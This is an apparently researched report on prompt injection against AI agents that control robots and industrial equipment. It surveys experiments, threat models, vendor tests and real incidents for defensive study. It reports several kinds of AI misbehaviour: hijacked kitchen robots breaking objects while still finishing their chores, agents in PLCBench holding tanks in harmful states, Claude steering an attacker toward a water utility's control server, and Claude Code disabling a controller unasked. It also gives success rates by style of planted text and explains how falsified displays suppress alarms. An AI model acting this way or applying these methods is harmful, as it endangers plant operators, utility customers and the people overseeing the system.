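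The paper reports that 73% of the threats are high to critical, but its own list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. The small discrepancy may arise because the paper's table gives video streaming two rows, which would make the count 11 out of 15. The percentage is the share of attack types that scored highly. It doesn't measure how often any of them succeeds or how many users have suffered one. Almost every scenario got the top score for likelihood because the attack needs only a laptop, ordinary computing skills, less than a day's preparation and an email address.

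The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations. In a statement that Nassi, Cohen and Yair published on the project's website, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but reported substantial changes. Gemini now asks for explicit approval of potentially risky operations, including device control and actions that span applications. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links, added a classifier that looks for malicious instructions, and reran the researchers' prompts with many variations.

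The classifier acts at or before step 3 of the six steps, and the confirmation acts at step 5. Google did the testing internally, so the results rest on its word. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but they did so by rescoring the likelihood on paper. For example, they lowered the risk of the window-opening attack from critical to medium because they assumed an attacker would now need expert skills, a cluster of processors and months of work.

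### Measured rates in a robot kitchen

None of these demonstrations gives a success rate for each channel. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) measured some per-channel rates in *When Prompts Control Robots*, using a simulated household kitchen where robots controlled by a language model did chores such as putting bread, lettuce and tomato in the fridge.

The experiment compared two channels for the planted text. In the direct channel, the text appeared next to the robot's assigned task, as if somebody had tampered with the task queue. In the scene channel, it appeared in the list of things the robot could see, as if the robot had read a notice on the counter. The planted text called for the robot either to break a mug and an egg, or to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door, in that order.

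The table shows the share of these planted actions that a single robot completed, averaged over five runs. The researchers tried only three of the five styles of text on the knife goal.

| Style of planted text | Mug and egg, scene | Mug and egg, direct | Knife, scene | Knife, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 20% | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| Claim of authority | 50% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
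| False notice about the surroundings | 70% | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| Corrupted version of the real task | 20% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Text in the format of robot commands | 70% | 60% | 5% | 60% |

A plain instruction worked less well when placed in the scene than when placed in the task, so the model partly distinguished what it saw from what it had to do. Including a claim of authority or wording the instruction as a plausible notice removed most of that difference. A sign on the counter was about as effective as a tampered task at getting the model to break two objects.

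The longer sequence was harder to trigger, especially through the scene channel. For the three styles tested on both goals, the average success rate fell from 63% to 15% in the scene channel, but only from about 57% to 45% in the direct channel. The 5% in the last row is one completed action out of 20. An attacker who could only place text in the robot's view could get it to do something harmful, but could rarely get it to carry out a plan.

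Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the robot's software, which uses one module to plan and another to choose each action. They argue that scene text reaches only the module that chooses actions, so the planner keeps returning the robot to its proper chores. This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the drop itself. It does not fit easily with a later experiment in the same paper, in which the planner did produce harmful subtasks after text entered through a robot's observations.

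In 80 runs with one robot, it carried out the planted goal instead of its chore in 55% and achieved neither in 25%. It finished its chore without carrying out the planted goal in only 7.5%. In the remaining 12.5% it did both, putting away the food and also breaking things, so a supervisor who checked only whether the chore was finished would have missed these attacks.

In the two-robot setup, a single call to the language model chose both robots' actions. When the researchers planted text in both robots' observations, the robots together completed all the harmful actions, compared with 90% through the direct channel. Planting text only in the observations of the first robot, Alice, made the second, Bob, perform harmful actions in all five runs, and in three out of five when the condition was repeated, although Bob's own observations were clean. Text planted in Bob's observations never affected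 Alice.

The researchers attribute this to Alice coming first in the shared prompt. They say the model had already chosen Alice's action when it reached Bob's text. This can't be quite right, because a language model processes its whole input before it outputs anything. Whatever the cause, the pattern also held with three robots, where text given to the last one never spread to the others.

Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the spread in all five runs. But the robots still shared a memory, and a text written to exploit this got Bob to break the egg in one of five runs.

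These figures come from 252 runs in one simulated kitchen with one model, GPT-4o-mini, and with only five runs per condition, chance could have shifted them considerably. The system had no safety filters. The researchers inserted the scene text directly into the robot's observations instead of having a camera read a real notice, so they regard their rates as an upper bound for a robot with imperfect text recognition. For a different model, the rate could be higher or lower.

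### Three routes through a robot's software

An experiment of this kind tests only a few of the ways an attacker could get in, while a threat model is meant to list them all. Analysts diagram the system and ask what an attacker could send across each boundary. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies this method to a ground robot that takes its commands from a nearby server, which consults a language model in the cloud. The paper identifies six places where data crosses a boundary: the user's interface, the connection to the cloud model, an external camera, outside information services, the wireless link to the robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings. It then traces three attacks from end to end.

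In the shortest attack path, a malicious or compromised operator types an instruction. The interface checks the instruction's format but can't detect malicious intent. The server adds context and sends everything to the cloud model, which returns an unsafe plan, and the server translates the plan into commands for the robot. No component independently checks whether the plan is safe, so the only safeguard is the cloud model's training, which the instruction is designed to defeat.

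In another attack, the attacker places text or an altered image in front of the external camera. Software turns the camera's picture into a written description, which goes into the model's prompt. Words on a sign can therefore become an instruction that changes the whole plan, whereas an ordinary vision system might mistake the sign for an obstacle.

The remaining attack is the hardest to detect. Some cloud models can consult outside services while preparing an answer. If an attacker has tampered with one of these services, it might return a note stating that site policy has suspended obstacle avoidance in the area. The model uses the note to prepare a plan, and the robot's own server receives only that plan, with no record that the model consulted an outside source.

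In the threat model, any of these attacks could also leave text in the system's stored memory. A single injection could then affect later tasks without further action by the attacker.

Each attack in the analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues draws on at least one published experiment, but they did not run any of the attacks on a robot and list such a test as future work. The analysis gives no probabilities. It is useful for showing where a record or a check would have to sit. A record on the local server, for example, would not help against an exchange that takes place entirely in the cloud.

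### From homes and robots to industrial plant

Steps 1 to 4 carry over almost unchanged to industrial systems. A calendar title, a notice in a kitchen and a supplier's bulletin all reach the model as text, and the resulting tool call has the same form whether it opens a window or writes a setpoint. The Gemini attack crossed from a calendar agent to a home agent, which closely resembles crossing from an engineer's email to a SCADA connector. It also got past protections built by Google, which had thought about the problem.

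The attack through an outside service would also work against the utility's cloud optimiser if the optimiser uses a language model that looks up information. The utility would still receive a new tank level every fifteen minutes, and its own logs would contain only those numbers.

Spoken words and visible text matter less in most plants at present. A PLC that switches a pump according to a float sensor, for example, doesn't process speech or images. These inputs become relevant when a company gives an assistant a microphone in the control room or has an inspection robot read labels and gauges.

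A plant has some protection that a home lacks, because outsiders know less about its equipment. Anyone can guess that an apartment has a window, and Google Home accepts a request in ordinary words to open it. Few outsiders know that a tank's target level is called `TANK1_SETPOINT`, or which value would cause trouble. But the agent can supply some of the knowledge an attacker lacks. The mock-up in the November experiments had a tool that listed every data point with its current value, so an attacker could in principle have written a request to operate the pump without knowing its tag name. GPT-4o's correction of the wrong value also suggests that an agent can make up for an attacker's ignorance. Hiding tag names from outsiders therefore protects a utility less if its agent has a complete list.

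Scene text seldom got the kitchen robot through four dependent actions. This suggests another limit on these attacks, because a harmful change to an industrial process may take several writes in the right order. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a more capable one might well manage the sequence, so it would be unwise to rely on this limit.

Harm also depends on the state of the equipment. Huang and colleagues give the example of a command to move forward, which is safe in open space and disastrous near a cliff. The command in the salary letter, to switch on a pump, was just as ordinary. Operators do this every day, and the damage in the fictional scenario occurred only because the pump started at the wrong moment. A filter that looks for dangerous words would find none in the command.

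The two settings differ most after step 6. In the simulated kitchen, nearly every harmful action the model attempted went through, and the household devices also carried out Gemini's commands. A plant may have a PLC that rejects a level of 40 metres, or a float switch that stops the pump whatever the command. But an attack on a plant can also do more damage. Nassi and colleagues rated the operational impact of the boiler attack as minor because the user could simply switch the boiler off again, but not every industrial process can be switched off so easily.

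Repairs also take longer in industrial control systems. Google had reported its new protections for Gemini by late June 2025, about four months after it learned of the attacks, and deployed them centrally to all users. A utility might have to get a comparable fix for a SCADA connector from whoever wrote the connector, then wait for the vendor and the plant to test it, so removing the write tool would be quicker.

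## From an accepted command to physical damage

A successful tool call writes a new value to the control system. That value causes harm only if it makes equipment act and the process then moves far enough, for long enough. If the water utility's pump starts by mistake and stops ten seconds later, it may add half a cubic metre of water to a tank that holds 50.

### What resists a bad command

Most large processes respond slowly. A tank takes time to fill and a furnace takes time to heat, so minutes can pass between a command and any serious consequence. But pressure in a full pipe can jump in a fraction of a second.

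A control loop can also undo an accepted command. Suppose the tank is at its setpoint, the PLC is in automatic mode, and a hijacked agent switches the pump on. A moment later, the PLC runs its program again, calculates that the tank needs no water, and switches the pump off. The log shows a successful write, but the water level hardly changes. The loop doesn't prevent harm if the agent changes the setpoint, because the PLC then works towards the wrong level. It also doesn't help in manual mode, where the PLC passes on whatever pump speed it receives.

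Operators may notice an odd trend on the screen, or hear a pump running when it shouldn't be. If they miss these signs, a trip may still stop the equipment or put it in a safe state. A trip is an automatic action triggered when a measurement passes a limit. Some trips are part of the PLC's program, and others work independently of it.

### How a command can still do damage

The most obvious way an accepted command can cause damage is by setting a value beyond what the equipment can take. A setpoint of 40 metres in a five-metre tank keeps the pump running indefinitely, because the level can never reach 40. Other harmful values are harder to spot. For example, a variable-speed drive may accept any speed its motor can reach, including speeds that would wreck the attached pump.

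A change can also be too fast for the process even if the old and new values are both normal. If a valve at the end of a long water main closes in one second instead of sixty, the water has to stop almost at once, and the resulting pressure surge can burst the pipe. A limit on the valve's position would not prevent this, since "closed" is a permitted position. The plant needs a limit on the valve's speed, which an engineer has to work out from the process. Such a limit can easily be set too high, as one of the simulated tanks in *PLCBench* shows. When the tank is more than 85% full, its controller starts draining it if the level reading rises by more than 1.5 percentage points between two scans. By the paper's equations, water can raise the level by only about 0.4 points per scan, so this check would catch a sudden jump in the reading but never the fastest possible filling.

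An ordinary action can do damage at the wrong stage of a process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food producer in which an intruder switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Opening a valve is an ordinary command there, like switching on the pump in the salary letter. The article does not link this attack to AI.

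A false display can cause harm by leading an operator to give a harmful command or fail to give a necessary one, even if the attacker sends no commands to the equipment. According to the same article, the FBI found manipulated data on operators' screens in a series of attacks on US facilities since at least March 2026. SANS warns that defenders who concentrate on the controllers can overlook the systems that operators use to monitor and manage the process.

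Finally, a command can stop equipment that should keep running. If an agent switches off the utility's pump while customers draw 0.02 cubic metres a second, a tank with a base of 10 square metres, holding water three metres deep, runs dry in 25 minutes. A trip that protects against overfilling doesn't help, because its safe state is a stopped pump. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that after attacks on internet-connected PLCs, several US water firms could no longer view their connected equipment, and some of it went out of service.

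A plant can also suffer a loss when nothing breaks or stops. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical maker of precision parts that discovers an intruder in its control system. The machines work, but the maker can no longer prove the temperatures and pressures at which it made the last batch, so the customer may refuse it. A trip protects the machinery and the people around it, but not these records.

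### Eleven minutes at the tank

The utility's tank has a base of 10 m² and is 5 m high, and the water in it is 3 m deep. Customers draw 0.02 m³ per second. A hijacked agent puts the pump in manual mode and sets the inflow to 0.05 m³ per second, a rate the pump can deliver safely and might well deliver on a busy morning.

The level rises at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base:

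(0.05 − 0.02) ÷ 10 = 0.003 metres per second

That is 18 centimetres a minute. Dividing each remaining height by this rate gives the timetable.

| Time after the command | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 m | The agent sets the inflow |
| 5.6 minutes | 4.0 m | The high-level alarm sounds |
| 8.3 minutes | 4.5 m | The trip stops the pump |
| 11.1 minutes | 5.0 m | The tank overflows, if the trip has failed |

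These times assume steady demand. If the agent acts at night, when customers draw almost nothing, the level rises at 0.005 metres per second. The alarm then sounds after 3.3 minutes, and water reaches the rim after 6.7 minutes.

In the daytime case, the operator has 5.6 minutes between the alarm and an overflow, and the trip should act halfway through. Once she understands the problem, she can stop the pump from her screen in a few seconds, and the level then falls by 12 centimetres a minute as customers use the water. Understanding the problem may take longer, because she has to notice the alarm among any others, rule out a faulty sensor and find out why the pump is in manual mode. If that takes two minutes, the level will have reached 4.36 metres.

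She can also gain time without stopping the pump. Halving the inflow to 0.025 m³ per second slows the rise by five-sixths, because only the excess over the outflow fills the tank. From 4.36 metres, she would have about 21 minutes before the tank overflowed, instead of three and a half.

However, if the agent is still running and rewrites the old value each time she changes it, she has to cut off its access or have someone control the pump locally. A technician who has to drive to a pumping station several kilometres away will probably arrive too late. If she asks the plant's AI assistant why the alarm is sounding, she may be asking the hijacked agent.

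### When the screen shows three metres

Now suppose the agent also makes the screen show a steady three metres. The effect depends on where the false number enters the system.

If only the SCADA server and the operator's screen have the false number, and the server generates the alarm from the same tag, the operator gets no alarm at 5.6 minutes. The PLC still receives the true level, so a trip in its program can stop the pump at 8.3 minutes. But that trip is now the operator's first sign of trouble, and it looks like a fault because her screen shows the tank only three-fifths full. She may try to restart the pump or ask a technician to bypass the trip.

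A false number inside the PLC is worse. If the PLC receives a level of 2.5 metres while the setpoint is 3, it runs the pump without a command, even in automatic mode, and any trip in the same program stays inactive. When one of the agents in *PLCBench* altered a sensor value, the PLC acted on the altered value. The benchmark allowed for this by recording the true state of the process separately. In the utility's tank, only a device with its own measurement, such as a float switch wired directly to the pump, would still stop the filling.

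An attacker who falsifies only the tank's level reading can be caught by comparing it with the flow readings. If those show 0.05 m³ per second flowing in and 0.02 flowing out, the tank should be gaining 1.8 m³ a minute, so an operator who sees a steady level can tell that at least one reading is wrong. To prevent this, the attacker would have to falsify a flow reading too, and keep it consistent with everything else the operator can see. Few operators are likely to do this calculation during a normal shift, but software can do it continuously.

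### Agents with orders to attack

Four recent tests show how far AI agents can get towards causing physical effects. In all of them, the researchers told the agents to attack or to develop an attack, rather than hijacking them through prompt injection. The tests therefore don't measure how often planted text succeeds, but they are evidence about what a capable agent could do once it has accepted a planted command.

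*PLCBench* is the most informative of the four for the tank. Its researchers, from Zhejiang University and the University of Bristol, connected four commercial PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to simulated processes. Ten times a second, the simulation sent sensor readings to the PLC and received the PLC's commands to pumps, heaters and valves. The controllers and their network traffic were real, but the equipment they controlled was simulated, so the tests could not cause physical damage.

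Each agent already had network access to a PLC. It received the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited process readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which of the PLC's values affected the process. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour. Five models each made three attempts on every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs.

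| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Got the PLC to accept a write | 141 |
| Wrote to a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held it in the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Almost every agent that could read from a controller could also write to it. But of the 141 runs in which an agent changed a value in a real controller, only 75 (53%) caused the intended harm.

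The results varied with the process and with the protection that the researchers had programmed into the PLC.

| Simulated process | Harmful goal | Protection in the PLC | Reached the goal after a relevant write |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | Stops filling and drains at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heater | Above 130°C | Stops heating and cools above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated tank | Above 85% full and above 60°C | Drains above 90% but leaves the heater as it was | 19 of 34 |
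| Four linked tanks | One above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | Stops the pumps if an upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

The single tank closely matches the utility's. In a five-metre tank, 85% is 4.25 metres, between the alarm and the trip, and 90% is 4.5 metres, the trip point. The agent's goal was therefore to keep the tank too full without spilling any water. The protection worked as designed and helped keep the tank too full. According to the published equations, it drains the tank only while the level is at 90% or above. If a manual command to fill is still in force, filling resumes as soon as the level drops below 90%, and the tank hovers there. A trip that stayed on until the level was well below 90% would have prevented this hovering. The heated tank's trip works that way, staying on until the level is under 75%.

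The other three processes also have a timer that returns the PLC to automatic mode after about three seconds of manual control, so an agent can't set a pump to manual and leave it. The four linked tanks were the hardest because raising one level disturbs the others, and 14 of the 33 agents that wrote to a relevant value never even produced the warning state.

Success rates differed widely between models. GPT 5.5 reached the goal in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each did so in between 5 and 15. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it wrote to a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other models combined. Control loops and trips of this kind were therefore only a minor obstacle for the strongest model tested.

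The 31% overall success rate is a poor estimate of the probability of disaster, because the researchers chose the thresholds that counted as harmful and did not test damage to equipment. The study also had no operators, though they could hardly have helped at the speed of the simulation. With its inlet open and its drain closed, the simulated tank goes from half full to 85% in under eight seconds. The utility's tank fills about 75 times more slowly, which gives operators a chance to intervene. The agents also faced no independent safety system. On the other hand, they had to work with unfamiliar protocols, which a hijacked agent with a ready-made connector would not have to do.

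### Tests by companies that sell security

The other three tests come from companies that sell security products or services and benefit from alarming results.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, tested whether AI models could get across an entire plant network. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitates a factory, with real PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm on a network divided into office, intermediate and production zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) dates the study to 6 October 2026 and reports that it tested two models from leading providers that Booz Allen declined to name. The operators gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code or technical documents.

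Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the models achieved all eight objectives. One run took a little over 16 minutes from the first breach of the perimeter to action in the control zone. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect, so the attacks were not fully autonomous. Moving the arm under supervision shows control of the equipment but falls some way short of damaging it.

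The defences had some effect. A controller refused a stop command at first, and in one run a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls and network segmentation delayed or blocked other actions, though the models often found another route.

A SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC that the models had identified. A model that reached the gateway could send commands to all of them and, according to its output, "make the operator screens lie". If a plant had connected an AI agent to such a gateway, an attacker who hijacked the agent through prompt injection would start there and could skip most of the 16-minute journey.

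The model took over an operator's display after first editing the wrong version and seeing no change. But Eurasia Review points out that the remark about lying screens describes an ability the model inferred. The test did not show that falsified readings would deceive a real operator. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and built the environment, and nobody has independently replicated the results yet. A month earlier, Booz Allen (2026) had launched a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers.

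The security company Forescout ran a narrower test that ended with a ruined controller. Its researchers had a working exploit for one WAGO PLC and wanted to adapt it to a related model. They gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the old exploit, the new controller's software and access to a real controller. The agent succeeded, but it needed substantial help from a researcher, who steered it away from dead ends and supplied missing analysis. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI.

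The researchers then asked the agent to extend the exploit so that an attacker could control the device remotely. While testing this, the agent wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and permanently disabled the device, which nobody had asked it to do.

Forescout concludes that the more immediate danger is "an authorized agent taking the wrong action" on a physical system. It is extrapolating from one laboratory accident, in which the agent was running low-level attack code that a plant's own assistant would have no reason to run. The accident does show that a failed attack can be as destructive as a successful one. If the utility's PLC stopped working in the same way, the pump might stop or keep running, depending on how an engineer had wired it, and no command from the operator's screen would reach it.

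Frenos, another security company, tested planning instead of execution. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos asked ten unnamed models to work out how to reach specific objectives in industrial systems. Key4biz's *Come l'AI aiuta a pianificare attacchi cyber a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that each model received information about the target, its starting access, the actions available and the goal. The researchers then used a simulation to check whether the plan would have worked.

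| Models | Success in planning |
|---|---|
| Three leading frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Most of the 16,980 tests that Frenos counts were single decisions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, only 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan and 576 were simulated runs. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and Frenos does not claim to have shown that they can carry out an attack by themselves. The company's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple set-up, so a better one might raise the scores. Frenos (2026) sells a platform that uses an AI agent to help simulate attacks on industrial networks, so it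 has an interest in finding that AI plans such attacks well.

### How much the planted text has to explain

Many attackers have had access to industrial equipment without knowing what to do with it. The first Help Net Security article argues that knowledge of the process is scarce. Whoever destroyed the food producer's compressors understood refrigeration. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, was apparently meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure, but an error made it delete itself before it reached that stage, and the function that should have changed the process only added text to a file. The *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) from Dragos, another seller of OT security, reports that in 2025 attackers began actively mapping control loops to learn how to manipulate physical processes.

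An agent could supply part of this knowledge. In the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, a model pointed out an industrial gateway to an attacker who had been looking for data to steal. A hijacked agent inside a plant may have current readings, engineering documents and a list of tags.

In *PLCBench*, easier access to the controls did not make agents any better at steering the process. A separate set of 60 runs replaced the four makers' protocols with one common interface to a software PLC. Every agent then wrote to a relevant value, compared with 137 of 240 on the physical controllers. But only half of the 60 went on to reach the harmful goal, slightly less than the 55% among agents that got equally far on the physical controllers.

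More information about the process seemed to help the agents. The researchers repeated 90 runs on two of the PLCs and three of the processes, this time with extra readings that included the state of the control loop. Among the agents that wrote to a relevant value, the share that reached the goal rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. An assistant installed at a plant to explain alarms and trends would normally have readings like these, and a SCADA connector would provide the common interface.

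The planted text could therefore state only a goal, such as overfilling the tank, and leave the agent to find the tag, the pump's capacity and the trip point. But the hijacked agent would then have much more to do. Successful runs in *PLCBench* took a median of 42 actions to reach the harmful goal. An engineer who had asked for a summary of a service bulletin might wonder why it was taking so long, and any approval step would give him many chances to refuse. The agent would also have to stay on the attacker's task throughout, and the simulated kitchen robots seldom completed even four harmful actions when the planted text was in their surroundings. A model might well also refuse an openly harmful goal.

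An attacker who knows the plant can avoid most of these problems by asking for one specific write that looks routine. The instruction can be to set a pump to a flow it often runs at, so the agent doesn't need a harmful goal. A former contractor might know enough to write that instruction, but a stranger probably would not if the process is complicated. Attacking a tank takes little knowledge, because anyone can guess that it will overflow if more water goes in than comes out.

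An outsider mostly lacks local detail, such as which valve feeds which vessel, where the trips are set and which stage the process has reached. An agent with access to the plant's manuals and live readings can look these up, and the attacker doesn't have to see them. If its first write has no effect, the agent can try something else, as the models in the Booz Allen tests did. *PLCBench* therefore recommends separating detailed monitoring data from permission to write, so that an assistant that can explain the whole process cannot also change it.

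## What the recorded incidents show

No public report appears to describe a confirmed case of prompt injection operating industrial equipment outside research. The closest match is still veganmosfet's test, which used a salary letter to switch on a pump in a mock-up of a SCADA system. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is not a closer match, because it concerns Forescout's laboratory accident, in which nobody had planted any text.

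Companies that track attacks on industry report no closer case. In the *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) knew of no public report of an AI independently attacking industrial automation. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* likewise states that the company's investigations have not found attackers using autonomous AI this way. Both statements concern the attackers' own AI. Neither company would necessarily hear about it if a utility's AI assistant changed a setpoint because of a sentence in a supplier's bulletin.

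### What the lack of reports can show

Ginter and colleagues compile a yearly count of deliberate cyberattacks with physical consequences, such as a stopped production line or damaged equipment. They found 57 for 2025, down 25% from 76 in 2024. Two of the three work for or with an incident repository called ICS STRIVE, and Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware that separates plant networks from other networks. Such a vendor gains from a high count, so reporting a fall does not obviously serve its commercial interest.

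Most of the 57 attacks were ransomware, and some hit only office computers but still forced a plant to stop. For 65% of the incidents (about 37), public reports did not explain how the attack had impaired physical operations. If one of those 37 had begun with a prompt injection, readers could not tell from the published account.

The victim might not know that prompt injection caused an incident. An injected write looks like any other, so a utility that finds an unexpected setpoint of 40 may well attribute it to a typing error. Many OT systems keep poor logs, and any record of what the agent read may exist only on an engineer's laptop.

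A victim who does recognise an attack often has no duty to tell the public. According to Ginter and colleagues, rules that require reports to government usually provide anonymity, and lawyers seem to be advising companies to publish only what the law requires. Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* explains that after attacks on more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July 2026, the state named only the four cities that had already come forward, because state law makes individual cyberattack reports nonpublic.

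Suppose, for illustration, that victims recognise one successful injection in four, and that one recognised case in four becomes public. Each successful attack then has a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming public. The chance that none has become public would be 88% after two successful attacks and about 4% after 50. The lack of reports is therefore much better evidence against dozens of successful attacks than against one or two.

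The incident record is also better evidence against large effects than small ones. Ginter and colleagues argue that people notice when the lights go out, whatever a company's lawyers advise about disclosure, and they reject the idea that victims are hiding huge numbers of serious incidents. They cite a 2025 SANS survey in which about ten of 330 respondents, a number they consider small, had suffered an outage or a degraded engineering system after a security incident.

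But ten in 330 is 3%, which is a high rate if it applies widely. The US alone has about 50,000 community water systems, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, and 3% of those would be 1,500. The comparison is very rough, because the ten include staff mistakes and small water utilities probably differ from the organisations that answer SANS surveys, but it suggests that minor incidents far outnumber the 57 on the public list. Ginter and colleagues accept that victims may be covering up some minor incidents.

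Subtle sabotage can go unnoticed for years. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program with core parts dating from 2005, which security researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered about two decades later. It spread through Windows networks and corrupted the results of engineering simulations, including some relevant to nuclear weapons. It did not touch machinery, and engineers saw no sign of a problem. Planted text that made an AI assistant falsify maintenance reports could be similarly hard to spot.

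There may also have been few opportunities for an attack. According to the SANS figures for AI in OT, AI can write to control systems at perhaps one organisation in ten, and many of those AI systems don't read text. If few attackers have tried, the public record could contain no successes even if most attempts would work. The record is therefore weak evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed against a plant that has a text-reading agent with write access.

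### Hidden text and office assistants

Evidence about prompt injection against deployed agents comes from office software. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers disclosed in 2025. Collard explains in *Beware the poisoned prompt* that an attacker could hide instructions in an email. When the user asked for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant would read those instructions and silently send sensitive documents to the attacker, without the user having to click on anything.

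Collard presents EchoLeak as a "devastating reality" but names no victim or stolen document. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, but a flaw can be listed there without any criminal having used it. Collard works for KnowBe4, which sells security training, and the article reads more as a warning to customers than as a report on an incident.

The EchoLeak demonstration is evidence that the first four steps of an attack on a plant can work, from the planted text to the model's action. The approval step did not stop the attack because the user never saw a request. EchoLeak did not test a write to equipment. The assistant leaked documents it could already open, whereas an attack on a pump requires a tool that can make changes and a control system that accepts them.

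Collard's other example is a real incident in which someone persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to sell a luxury vehicle for $1 by telling it that it was a helpful assistant that always agreed. The incident shows that members of the public will manipulate a deployed model when they get the chance, but this was direct injection, so no document had to carry the instruction, and the dealership could see the conversation.

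Collard cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 87% of respondents considered AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk. That category is much broader than prompt injection, and the survey measures what people expect or fear, so it can't substitute for incident records.

### Attackers who used AI near control systems

In January 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign that hit nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Dragos, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the work and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and produce reports in Spanish.

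The attacker told Claude to gather information across the utility's office network. Claude found a server running vNode, software that passes data between control systems and office systems and has a web page for monitoring and control. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* notes that nobody had specifically asked Claude to look for industrial systems. Claude still classed the server as a high-value target and recommended it as a priority.

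The vNode login page required only a password. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists combining default passwords with ones tailored to the utility, and ran two rounds of automated guessing. Every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems or seen any of the utility's industrial operations.

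AI's role came to light only because Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. Dragos examined more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts that AI had generated. One was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude wrote and kept improving as the attacker reported what worked. The techniques were publicly available, and Dragos considers the speed of the work more significant than its quality. A utility with only its own logs would probably have seen a burst of failed logins and no sign that a language model had picked the target.

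In the Monterrey incident, the person instructing the model wanted the intrusion, so it was not a prompt injection and provides no evidence about how planted text takes control of an agent. It does support the idea that planted text would not need to give detailed instructions, since Claude worked out for itself which server led towards the plant. The attack failed at a login, which a hijacked agent may already have passed.

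A second case involves the controllers more directly. In August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs. According to their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), the attackers search the internet for exposed or poorly protected controllers, then run scripts that combine AI-written code with a freely available industrial software library. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and write a PLC's memory and program.

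The agencies call this an active threat and report read and write operations on the controllers' data. They judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and developing the ability to disrupt them later. The advisory describes no physical effects and gives no count of victims or successful writes. It is evidence that AI-written code can carry a command to a real controller, which is roughly the last step of the injection path, but the attackers connected to the PLCs directly and no plant's own agent was involved.

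### Overflowing tanks and stopped plants

Attacks with clear physical effects have needed much less technology. In January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a remote control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer cites the US Treasury for these details. According to Fortune (2024), city manager Ramon Sanchez told CNN that officials shut the system down and ran it by hand, and said the disinfectant system was unaffected.

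Muleshoe is the closest real case to the example of the imaginary utility's tank. An outsider used the ordinary controls, and the tank overflowed despite whatever protection it had. The case supports the last part of the path, from an accepted command to a physical effect, but it provides no evidence about whether a document could have made an agent send the command.

Hacktivists also used internet-exposed controls to open the floodgates of a Norwegian dam in 2025. Ginter and colleagues report that the dam ran incorrectly for hours. A command can evidently stay in effect for a long time at a small site that nobody is watching, so an operator may not always catch an injected one.

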